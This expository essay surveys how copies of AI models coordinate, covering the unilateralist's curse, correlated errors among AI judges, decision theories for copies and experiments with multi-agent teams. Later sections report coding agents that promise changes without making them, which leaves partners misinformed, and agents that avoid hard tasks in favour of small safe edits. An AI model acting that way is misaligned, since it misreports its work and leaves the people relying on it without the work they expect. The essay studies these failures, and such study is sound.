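The probability p depends on how bad the action is. In Bostrom and colleagues' main model, each agent sees the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly favours the action 16% of the time, and a group of four takes it about half the time. Errors matter much less for good actions, because someone is likely to recognise their value even if one or two agents are too cautious.

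The curse works in reverse when any agent can block an action. In Norse myth, the goddess Hel agreed to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld. A team of copies has the same problem if any copy can veto a change to a program. Ten reviewers who each independently reject 10% of good changes by mistake will block 65% of them.

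### When copies make the same mistakes

The figure of 65% assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which is rarely true of copies. If ten copies always made the same judgment, the harmful action would happen 10% of the time. Shared errors therefore protect against the curse, but they also prevent one copy from catching another's mistakes.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly language models' judgments correlate. They collected 174,384 votes by 28 models to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. In their basic model, each agent has a hidden score with one part shared by all agents and one part of its own, and it approves if the score passes a cutoff. The "latent correlation" is the proportion of the variation in scores that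 comes from the shared part. It was about 0.6 for open-weight models from different families. For repeated samples from one model, the mean was 0.84 and the median was 1.00.

The next table applies this model to agents that each wrongly favour a harmful action 10% of the time. The last column uses Li and Hai's formula for the error rate of a majority vote in a very large group.

| Latent correlation | At least one of ten acts | Majority of a very large group favours acting |
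|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | close to 0% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 5% |
| 0.84 | 24% | 8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

As the correlation rises, both columns approach the error rate of a single agent. Li and Hai prove that, for a group of fixed size, this happens under every voting rule from "any one may act" to unanimity. In their tests, taking a majority vote of three samples from one model hardly reduced losses.

Their correlations come from judges that all saw the same item. Copies with different evidence err for more varied reasons, so the curse is strongest when copies act on information that the others lack. Ten copies reading ten different files could be closer to the 65% in the first row than to the 24% in the third.

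Shared errors can help or hurt, depending on how the copies' work fits together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* gives the example of two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. If either mistake is enough to ruin the result, the failure rate is 36% with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If one judgment is a backup for the other, so that only a double mistake does harm, the failure rate is 4% with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones.

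The same study found that better models gain less from backups than their accuracy suggests. When judging teammates they had some evidence about, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong 11% of the time. All three copies misread the same teammate 16% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 9% with Claude Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those rates would have been 3.4% and 0.15%.

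In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) examines what happens when a system treats several reports from one source as separate evidence. Bara had agents extract information from made-up documents, using more than 20,000 calls to a language model. A method that assumed the reports were independent gave a range that contained the true answer 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same evidence, because the range became far too narrow. Adding separate pieces of evidence closed the gap between this method and one that accounted for shared sources.

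Errors in repeated readings of the same document were also correlated, at about 0.72. By the standard formula for equally correlated measurements, m readings are worth m/(1 + 0.72(m − 1)) independent ones. Ten readings are worth about 1.3, and no number is worth more than 1.4. Bara also proves that no method can reliably tell from the reports alone whether they repeat one piece of evidence or confirm it independently. A system that pools reports from copies therefore needs to record what each copy read.

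Switching to different models helps only partly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites Kim and colleagues' evaluation of more than 350 language models, in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

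### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for agents who are acting for the common good and could each act, or block the others, without anyone's help. Each agent should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The paper describes several ways to achieve this.

The agents can first share their evidence and reasoning. This addresses the cause of the problem, but it takes time, and the agents may not know who else is in a position to act. Sometimes sharing is itself dangerous. The vaccine scientists, for example, would have to describe the virus to others to ask whether they should describe it. People may also disagree after hearing the same arguments.

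An agent that can't consult the others can still correct for its position by requiring a higher estimate before it acts. Its decision to act matters only if all the others have decided against acting, so it should judge the action's likely value on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when the values of possible actions average zero and vary about as much as the agents' errors. One agent should act whenever its estimate is above 0, two agents should each require 0.54, and four should each require 1. With a threshold of 1, four agents take an action whose true value is −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they act on any positive estimate.

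The right bar for a copy's estimate of an action's value, above which it should act, depends on how independent the copies' errors are. Suppose an action has a true value of +1, and four copies with identical errors all set the bar at 1 because they believe their errors are independent. They take the action only 50% of the time, while a single agent with a bar of 0 would take it 84% of the time. Copies that do not know how alike they are may become too cautious in trying to avoid recklessness.

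A simpler remedy is to let one agent decide. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a rule that only the tallest person able to act may do so, and only if they think it worthwhile. In their simulation, this did nearly as well as the carefully calculated bar. The rule suits copies because it works however correlated their judgments are. The chance of a harmful action is 10% whether or not the other nine would have agreed. Its weakness is that the agent that decides may lack a fact that another agent has.

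A majority vote does better when errors are independent. If ten agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, six or more will be wrong together about once in 7,000 votes. In the simulation, majority voting did almost as well as perfect knowledge would. In the table, even a very large vote among copies with a correlation of 0.84 has an error rate of 8%, which is hardly better than letting one copy choose.

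If the agents can't hold a vote, each can imagine one and act only if it thinks most of the others would approve. This remedy depends on predicting the others well, and people often overestimate how much others share their views. Copies with the same evidence would make this mistake less often, but they also need the remedy least.

An objection to all these remedies is that defying the majority has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. They admit that history does not clearly favour conformity, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on that admission. In reply to the objection, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, and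 that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right level of independence. The second reply applies to groups with a strong habit of conformity, so the right amount of caution depends on the group's other biases.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions already deal with many cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, even though rivals might have held back, because later tests exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups. By the same reasoning, a copy can follow its own judgment when proposing a code change that someone will review, but it should be much more careful before deleting the only backup.

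### Facts that no copy has alone

Letting one agent decide, setting a higher bar and taking a vote all fail when the agents hold different parts of the answer. Suppose four copies have to choose between two job candidates, Smith and Jones. All four know the same three facts in Smith's favour. Each also knows a different, equally important fact in Jones's favour. Each copy is right to favour Smith on its own evidence, so they vote for Smith unanimously, although their combined evidence favours Jones by four facts to three.

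Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The vote fails because it counts the copies' conclusions, and the three facts about Smith influence all four conclusions. The copies can find the better candidate only if each mentions the fact the others lack and the others give it proper weight.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of this kind on its own models. Groups of four agents chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. The shared facts pointed to the wrong option, while decisive facts for the right one were known only to individual agents. The agents discussed and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model and counted how often the right option won a majority.

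| | Right option chosen |
|---|---|
| Groups of Claude Mythos 5 | about 85% |
| Groups of the other models | 17% to 36% |
| One agent with all the facts | close to 100% |

The last row rules out the explanation that the choices were too hard. The lowest-scoring groups also did considerably worse than chance, as one would expect if the shared facts had led them towards the wrong option. If a majority means at least three votes out of four, agents that each tossed a coin would have reached the right option 31% of the time.

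Anthropic notes that human groups fail in much the same way. Discussion centers on what everyone already knows, and people either never mention facts that only they know or stop raising them once the group seems to agree. A copy may also be unable to tell that its fact is unusual, since it cannot see what the others have read.

Telling copies to trust one another more would be a risky fix, because an agent that readily accepts a lone dissenter's report will do better with a hidden profile but will also be easier for a single liar to fool. In a separate test, Anthropic gave one agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that any might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle catch the liar through contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet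 models fell to about 62%.

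## Choosing a policy for all copies at once

Copies with a shared goal often fail because each chooses only its own act, while the result depends on what they all do. One response is to treat the copies' choices as a single decision. Whether a copy can reason this way depends on what it should assume about the other copies when it weighs its options, which theories of rational choice disagree about.

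Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories. All three tell an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, but they differ on what the agent should imagine when it considers an option:

- In causal decision theory, the agent imagines what the act would cause and holds everything else fixed, including the choice of a copy in another room.
- In evidential decision theory, the agent treats the act as evidence and asks what it would expect if it learned that it had chosen that act.
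- In functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the agent imagines that its decision procedure gives a different output. Whatever depends on that procedure changes too, including the choice of any copy that runs it.

If V is the value of the outcome and a is an option, agents who follow these theories maximise different averages:

- causal: E(V | do(act = a));
- evidential: E(V | act = a);
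- functional: E(V | do(output of the procedure = a)).

The word "do" marks an intervention, in which the agent sets one variable directly and recomputes only what depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the functional version with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes little sense to imagine the sum having a different answer on only one of them.

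### Selfish copies in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two copies of one program play the 5-3-1-0 prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about its own payoff. If they reason causally, each assigns a fixed probability q to the other cooperating. Defecting then has an expected payoff 1 + q higher than cooperating, so both copies defect and get 1 each.

An evidential reasoner lets its estimate of the other copy's choice depend on its own. Let r be the probability that the other copy chooses alike, whichever option the reasoner takes. Then:

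- cooperating yields 3r on average;
- defecting yields r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r.

Cooperating is better when 7r is greater than 5, that is, when r is above 5/7, or about 71%. Compared with defecting, cooperating gains 2 when the choices match (3 instead of 1) and loses 5 when they differ (0 instead of 5), so matches must outnumber mismatches by more than 5 to 2.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An evidential reasoner then cooperates if r is above 50.05%.

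A high rate of agreement between copies does not prove that r is high enough. Suppose each copy cooperates at random 5% of the time, independently of the other. They choose alike 90.5% of the time, but nearly always because both defect. When one copy cooperates, the chance that the other does too is still only 5%, so each can expect 0.15 from cooperating and 1.2 from defecting. Applying the 5/7 rule to real copies therefore requires knowing how often the other copy cooperates when the first one does.

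A functional reasoner facing an exact copy considers only two outcomes. Either the shared procedure outputs "cooperate" and both get 3, or it outputs "defect" and both get 1. The reasoner therefore cooperates. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) extends this to agents that are merely similar. If their decisions are 80% correlated, the reasoner assumes the other agent will match its choice with probability 0.8. With the payoffs used here, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.4 and defecting 1.8.

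Evidential and functional reasoners disagree when two things are correlated but neither depends on the agent's decision procedure. In a standard example, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself does no harm. On the usual account, an evidential reasoner gives up smoking because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. A functional reasoner smokes because the lesion does not depend on what anyone decides. Copies of one model make matching choices in large part because they share weights, so the two theories will usually agree about them.

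Philosophers still dispute whether cooperation is rational here. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends defection for two people who know little about how the other decides and will never face this situation again. Copies that know they share code are in a different position, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks a selfish agent should defect even against her clone. In his example, each clone serves one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten.

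Schwarz would rather change what the agents care about. If each clone counts the other's sentence as much as her own, the total is 2 years if both stay silent and 10 years otherwise. Staying silent is then never worse than confessing, even for a causal reasoner. Giving agents a common aim is a familiar solution, and a developer who writes the copies' goal can use it without taking a side in the dispute.

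Language models don't seem to favor one side consistently either. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) quotes two replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 about a partner that was 80% similar. In one, the model defected because defection was dominant, while in the other it cooperated after calculating that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4.

### Two numbered copies

The correlation that helps copies in the prisoner's dilemma hurts them when they need to act differently. In the XOR game, two players score 1 only if one chooses A and the other B. If r is the probability that they choose the same option, an evidential reasoner expects 1 − r from either choice. That is about 0.29 at r = 5/7 and zero for exact copies, for whom functional reasoning gives the same result. To do better than tossing coins, the copies need different inputs and a rule that uses the difference.

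In 2010, Wei Dai described a case in which the copies have different inputs and updateless decision theory, which he had proposed the year before, still seemed to fail. A powerful being copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

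In the first version of Dai's theory, UDT1, an agent considers each output it could give to the input it has received and picks the one with the best consequences overall. Copy 1 therefore has to work out what its own choice implies about copy 2's. Dai considered two possibilities:

1. Perhaps choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A. By symmetry, choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B. Both options then seem worth nothing, and the copies do get nothing.
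2. Perhaps choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B. By symmetry, choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses A. Both options then seem equally good, so copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way from its own number and also choose A, so again they get nothing.

Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, tells the agent to set its input aside at first. It chooses the best complete mapping from inputs to outputs, and only then looks up the output for the input it received. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping f as:

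EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

The sum runs over every possible history E of the world. M(f, E) is the probability that E would happen if the agent's program implemented f, and U(E) is the utility of that history. The agent finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X) on input X. The formula for UDT1 uses M(X, Y, E) instead of M(f, E), which is the probability that E would happen if the program returned the single output Y on input X. It does not specify what the program does with other inputs.

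With two inputs and two outputs, there are only four mappings to compare.

| Mapping | Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | $0 |
| 2 | B | B | $0 |
| 3 | A | B | $20 |
| 4 | B | A | $20 |

Mappings 3 and 4 tie. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way, for example by taking the mapping that comes first in the list. Copy 1 then chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and they collect the $20.

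A defender of UDT1 can reply that the original theory also works if the agent starts with the right beliefs. If copy 1 is sure that copy 2 will choose B, and copy 2 is sure that copy 1 will choose A, each will pick the option that earns the money. But whoever gave the copies those beliefs would, in effect, already have chosen mapping 3.

UDT1.1 is close to team reasoning, in which each player finds the team's best plan and does their own part, but its plan covers every input a player might receive. UDT1.1 also explains why labels such as "A0" and "A1" helped otherwise identical copies divide up their targets. If both copies had received the same label, the mapping would have had only one entry, and they would have had to go back to choosing at random.

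A copy that chooses a whole policy still needs a reason to think that the other copies' policies will change with its own. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that choosing policies is not enough to make an agent cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary physical sense of cause, the agent's policy does not affect the twin's, so a selfish agent would choose a policy of defecting. Functional decision theory links the two policies by treating both as the output of one procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares work with single actions in their paper but note that their preferred version compares policies, which matters in some problems with several agents.

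### Following the best policy alone

The post *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* argues that players need only have the same utility function, although UDT1.1 seems to require that they all run the same program. The post extends the earlier proof about common-payoff games from actions to policies, so the best combination of policies is also a Nash equilibrium. If everyone uses updateless reasoning, nobody can gain by switching alone, and the players get the highest attainable expected payoff.

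The argument covers Dai's copies, Psy-Kosh's problem and the absent-minded driver, but not the prisoner's dilemma, because its players value the same outcome differently. The post's author had long told people that updateless decision theory was unusable in real life, because the usual version requires an agent to prove detailed theorems about other agents' minds. But players with the same utility function have no incentive to cheat one another, so the author thought they could do without such proofs.

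The commenter who objected that "nay" is a mistake if the other deciders all say "yea" concluded more generally that the argument justifies assuming the others will follow the best policy, but does not remove the need for that assumption. The author accepted this wording and admitted to repeatedly changing their mind about the whole idea. The commenter seems right, and Regan's co-operative utilitarians avoid the problem only because they first find out who else is willing to cooperate.

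Copies can follow a good joint policy without being updateless reasoners. *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* proves a related result for an agent that has no memory and responds only to what it currently observes. If the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility overall, every action it takes is also best by causal standards, provided that it judges how likely it is to be in each situation by how often it expects to be there. For example, the absent-minded driver has no reason to depart from the best plan when he reaches an exit. However, worse policies can also pass this test, just as worse outcomes can be equilibria.

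A developer can therefore tell causal reasoners a good joint policy and leave them to follow it, as long as each expects the others to do so. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports that decision theories also agree for people who submit strategies to a tournament and care about total welfare. Whether these people treat the other entries as fixed or choose one strategy for everyone like themselves, the best way for them to be altruistic is to make their altruism conditional.

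Ties are harder to deal with when the players run different programs. In Dai's case, a player numbered 1 that uses mapping 3 chooses A. If its partner uses mapping 4, the partner also chooses A, and they get nothing, although each is following an optimal policy. More generally, Garrido-Merchán (2026) argues in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a central planner can treat a common-payoff game as one decision over joint actions and calculate the correct optimal value, but that this doesn't show which of several equally good joint actions each agent will pick.

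*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* treats tie-breaking as a technical assumption that every decision theory makes. That seems fair for copies, which can share a rule. But two different programs labelled with a spade and a club might not list the labels in the same order, in which case they would again lack an agreed convention.

### Does UDT1.1 select an equilibrium or make one reachable?

In the discussion under that post, the author and a critic disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds. The critic thought it was a way to select an equilibrium, because the best joint policy is one equilibrium among several and an agent that compares whole policies picks it over the worse ones. The author thought UDT1.1 instead lets agents reach equilibria that UDT1 cannot, and offered two games to show the difference.

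In one game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. They each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. This Hi-Lo game has two stable outcomes, but the author held that UDT1 can solve it. Because Alice and Bob receive the same input, a UDT1 agent can prove that if everyone with this input presses button 2, everyone wins $200.

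In the other game, an experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both obey, both win $100 if only one does, and otherwise they win nothing. The author described this game as having a single equilibrium that UDT1 cannot reach. An agent told to press button 1 can suppose that everyone with that instruction obeys, but the payoff does not follow from this if the other player has a different instruction. A UDT1.1 agent can evaluate the mapping "press whichever button you are told to" and prove that it earns $500.

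The critic replied that obeying is plainly better unless an agent thinks its own obedience makes the other's less likely. Even then, obeying is never worse, because a player who obeys wins at least $100 and one who disobeys wins at most $100, however their choices are related. A causal reasoner would therefore obey without any theory of policies. The difficulty arises only for an agent that will not act until it has proved exactly what an option will earn.

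The author agreed that the contrast depends on this strict, proof-based version of the two theories, and that it might be less clear if agents worked with probabilities. The critic added that UDT1 solves the Hi-Lo game only by assuming that Alice's and Bob's choices are linked. Each description of UDT1.1 therefore seems right for a different game. In Whiff and Poof's game, comparing whole policies selects the better of two stable outcomes. In Dai's game, the two good outcomes are equally good, and the benefit of UDT1.1 is that the copies reach one of them.

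### What counts as the same algorithm

Functional decision theory treats two agents' choices as one when they run the same procedure, which requires a way to tell when they do. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether they do. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it puts a minus sign in front of positive answers and omits it from negative ones. If people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. If the sign has its usual meaning there, they run different algorithms, even though the foreign calculator is physically the same in both cases.

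One reply is that the two calculators are equivalent for any practical purpose, since a simple translation turns one's answers into the other's. An agent can then ask whether another agent's choices correspond to its own, without asking whether their algorithms are "really" the same. MacAskill anticipates a similar reply and objects that, with enough freedom in the translation, almost any physical process would correspond to almost any algorithm.

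MacAskill also objects that the theory makes rational choice depend on tiny differences, because its advice can change when a regularity becomes sophisticated enough to count as a prediction. A sudden change in advice is not suspicious in itself. For example, an evidential reasoner in the 5-3-1-0 dilemma switches from defecting to cooperating as r passes 5/7, where the two options are equally good. The objection is stronger when a small change suddenly makes one option much better than the other.

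People can check whether two instances of a language model have the same weights, but they still have to decide what counts as the input. If the algorithm consists of the weights and the software that runs them, two instances with different prompts share a policy and have received different inputs. If the algorithm also includes the prompt, the instances are running different algorithms. UDT1.1 fits the first reading better, since it lets "Dev1" and "Dev2" follow one mapping while they do different jobs. Under either reading, it is still unclear what an instance should assume about a compressed version of the same model, or about its successor. An evidential reasoner has less trouble with those cases, because r is a probability that someone can estimate from the two models' behaviour.

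### Supposing that one's own program does something else

A deterministic program that cooperates on a given input does so by mathematical necessity. When a functional reasoner asks what would happen if its procedure defected on that input, it is supposing something impossible, like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of their theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They consider this a technical problem, since mathematicians often reason sensibly about claims that may turn out to be impossible.

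Schwarz raises three problems:

- In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. If a procedure that in fact outputs "cooperate" had output "defect", it would follow that the twin defects, but also that she cooperates, or that she is a round square.
- The agent would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. Its probabilities would then no longer obey the ordinary rules.
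- It is unclear what the agent should hold fixed. When it supposes that its procedure gives a different output in one problem, it may or may not keep the procedure's outputs in other problems as they are.

The last of these is the difficulty Dai found in UDT1, where copy 1 could not tell what to assume about the program's output for input 2. UDT1.1 avoids this difficulty within a single game because a complete mapping specifies both outputs. The other two remain, because the program can implement only one mapping and all the others are still impossible.

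Schwarz suggests the simpler supposition that one is the kind of agent who would choose a certain option. This could have been true, since such agents can exist. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek develops the same idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, arguing that an agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which algorithm it runs. Someone who is unsure can ask what would happen if their algorithm, whatever it is, recommended cooperation. Few people know their own algorithm, but an artificial agent that can read its source code might.

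Kocurek thinks even such an agent can proceed, for example by treating an impossible supposition as a change in what some words or symbols mean. The agent then reasons within the new interpretation, while a theorist describing its beliefs keeps the ordinary rules of probability. He does not claim this is a complete solution, because someone still has to say which interpretations are reasonable. He also does not defend functional decision theory as a whole, since he is a causal decision theorist.

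A developer who chooses a policy for copies can write a prompt that assigns the parser to Dev1 and the tests to Dev2, or one that does the reverse. Both are real options with ordinary causal effects, and the developer can try each and compare the results. The copies need impossible suppositions only when they have to work out the policy themselves while already running it.

Some critics also reject the choices that such policies require. In another of MacAskill's cases, an agent must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill the agent, and the right box costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and she is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, because an agent whose procedure outputs "left" will almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill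 thinks this is absurd for someone who can see the bomb. The case is a weaker objection to joint policies for copies with a common goal. If such a policy requires one copy to accept a loss, another existing copy will often gain more, whereas nobody gains when the agent takes the left box and dies.

### The cost of computing a joint policy

Even when everyone agrees that the copies should follow the best joint policy, finding it may take too long. With m actions and k possible inputs, there are m^k mappings from inputs to actions. Dai's case has four. If a copy instead makes ten choices between two actions and receives a yes-or-no observation after each of the first nine, it could face 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 different observation histories. A policy picks one of the two actions for each history, so there are 2^1023 possible policies, a number with 308 digits.

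Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied teams whose members share one reward but may each observe something different. A joint policy gives each agent a rule that maps everything it has observed so far to an action. They proved that no method, even one that avoids checking every joint policy, can quickly decide in every case whether any joint policy earns at least a given average reward. The result applies to problems with fewer steps than the world has possible states.

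| Who decides | What they observe | Difficulty of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Everything relevant | P-complete |
| One agent | Part of the situation | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents | Each its own part | NEXP-complete |

A computer can solve any problem in P in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Problems in PSPACE need only a polynomial amount of memory but may take far longer to solve. For problems in NEXP, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but finding one may take longer still. Mathematicians have proved that P and NEXP are different, so no polynomial-time method can exist for two or more agents. Unlike many results about hard problems, this one does not depend on the unproved assumption that P differs from NP.

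The proof uses a puzzle in which a huge square board must be covered with tiles, and only certain kinds may lie next to each other. Two agents each learn one randomly chosen location, without seeing the other's, and name a tile to put there. They lose points if their answers conflict, as when the locations are neighbours and the tiles do not fit. They can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if both answer from the same valid plan for the whole board. A short description can specify an enormous board, so a small two-agent problem can encode a very large puzzle. A single agent that saw both locations could name two tiles that fit together.

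These results describe the worst case, and many teams face easier problems. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein identify classes of team problems whose difficulty ranges from NEXP down to P. They look in particular at problems in which one agent's actions do not affect another's part of the world and each agent's observations are independent of the others'. Two instances come close to this when they work on separate files, but not when they keep changing the same file.

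A team can also settle for a policy that is good but not the best. If each copy does its own search, though, stopping early can leave them with incompatible policies, because their different contexts may have led them to search in different places. Copies that complete the search will find the same best value and can break ties by the same rule. A developer can avoid the mismatch by searching once, before any copy starts, and giving every copy the result.

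## Messages, roles and planners in teams of AI instances

A developer can settle every copy's policy in advance only if the job is predictable. Nobody can list every bug in a compiler or every step of a long proof beforehand, so copies on such projects have to divide the work as they go. Developers have let them talk as equals, given them fixed roles, and put one instance in charge.

### What messages add when the goal is shared

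Agents with a common goal normally have no reason to deceive one another. Suppose one instance knows a fact s, another must choose an action a, and both value the result at u(s, a). If the second instance believes the report it receives and picks the best action for the reported fact, an honest report leads to the highest value possible given s. A lie leads it to choose an action suited to some other fact, and that action can't be worth more given s and may be worth less. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Collaboration Gap* that negotiations, by contrast, often reward agents for withholding information or deceiving.

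The argument assumes that the listener uses information well. If a friend is always half an hour late, telling them that a 7:30 dinner starts at 7:00 may leave everyone better off.

Even a sincere promise can do harm. In the parser-and-tests game, suppose the first instance says it will write the parser, so the second writes the tests. If the first keeps its promise with probability k, they finish 2k + (1 − k) = 1 + k subtasks on average. Two instances that each pick a subtask by coin toss, without communicating, finish 1.5 on average, so the promise helps only if k is above one half.

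Coding agents often break such promises. *CooperBench* found that communication alone did not improve their coordination, and traced the failures to three causes. Some agents never passed on information that a joint decision required. Some promised changes but did not make them, while their partners assumed they had. Others were told of a partner's plan but wrote code that did not account for it. *AECP* (2026) observes that in the last two cases the message arrived but later actions did not match it. It proposes recording each commitment and checking the code against the record.

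Messages also take time. *Sanzaru* (2026) classifies failures in a bomb-defusal game whose players, called Deaf, Mute and Blind, can each use only some channels. In some games, the agents understood every message but took too many rounds to exchange them. In others, an agent worked out the right wire for one round, but the team cut it in the next, when the answer had changed. Some agents kept asking for confirmation of an instruction they already had, and others acted before there was an answer. Some also spoke to Deaf or gestured to Blind, then waited for a reply.

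### Two halves of a maze

Davidson and colleagues tested whether copies of a model can reach a common understanding by talking. They gave 32 models mazes on a six-by-six grid. In the team version, two copies of a model each received a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The copies could talk however they liked, but they had at most 50 turns to find a route and both had to agree to every move.

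A pair scored 1 for reaching the goal and less for stopping short. On an eight-step route, for example, a pair that stopped two steps from the goal would score 0.75. The researchers also gave both half-maps to a single instance, to separate the difficulty of combining the maps from the difficulty of working with a partner. About a third of the models did clearly worse with two half-maps than with one full map. Nearly all did worse when solving the maze with a copy of themselves than when working alone.

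Two copies of Grok 3 failed because one gave coordinates row first and the other gave them column first. Neither noticed, because the start (1, 1) and the goal (5, 5) are the same in either order. When the second copy reported a wall at (1, 2), the first accepted this even though its own map showed a clear path there. Their shared goal and complete honesty did not help, because they were describing different squares.

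The first message had a large effect. The next table gives average scores for OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

| Speaks first | Speaks second | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 0.88 |
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | o3 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 |

In the example Davidson and colleagues give, o3 opened by listing every square on its map, stating which number was the row, and asking about the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini tended to open by suggesting a move. When GPT-4.1 mini spoke first, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time, even though o3 could have vetoed any bad move.

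In a further test, o3 wrote only the opening message, and then a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini took its place. This substantially improved the score. When it wrote that message, o3 had seen only half the maze, so it could not have supplied the route. Bringing o3 in after two copies of the weaker model had been talking for a while helped less.

Poor coordination was mostly to blame, since many of the same models could solve the maze alone from the same two maps. The measured gap between solo and paired performance is probably out of date, because all the models date from 2025 or earlier and the stronger ones generally lost less by working in pairs.

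### Equal peers with a shared forum

The simplest way to organise a larger team is to give every agent the same instructions and somewhere to talk. Anthropic tried this in August 2026 with its 45-agent search for security flaws. The agents covered 15 open-source projects and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents to particular parts of the same projects.

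With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that models process. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team therefore found about 10 flaws per million tokens, compared with about 3 for the independent agents. But the independent agents had to search in core directories, while the team could search anywhere, and roughly half of the team's findings were outside those directories. Within them, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw.

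Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the team missed 9 that the independent agents found. A developer who wants to find as many flaws as possible has reason to run both. It's unclear whether the forum itself helped, because the independent agents, unlike the team, couldn't choose where to look. The model mattered a great deal, since a team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

Searching for flaws suits agents of equal status because an agent that misses one does not spoil the others' work. The coding company Cursor had more trouble when it asked agents to build large programs together. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes a first attempt in which agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, to keep two agents from taking the same task. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it,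 and twenty agents worked about as fast as two or three.

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This removed much of the waiting, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work. They all had the same goal, and each could contribute a little to it without attempting what the project most needed.

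Locks worked better in Carlini's compiler project, which had sixteen equal agents and no planner. Each agent claimed a task by creating a small lock file for that task, and if two claimed the same one, the version-control software made the second choose another. An agent that held its lock for too long therefore delayed one task instead of the whole team.

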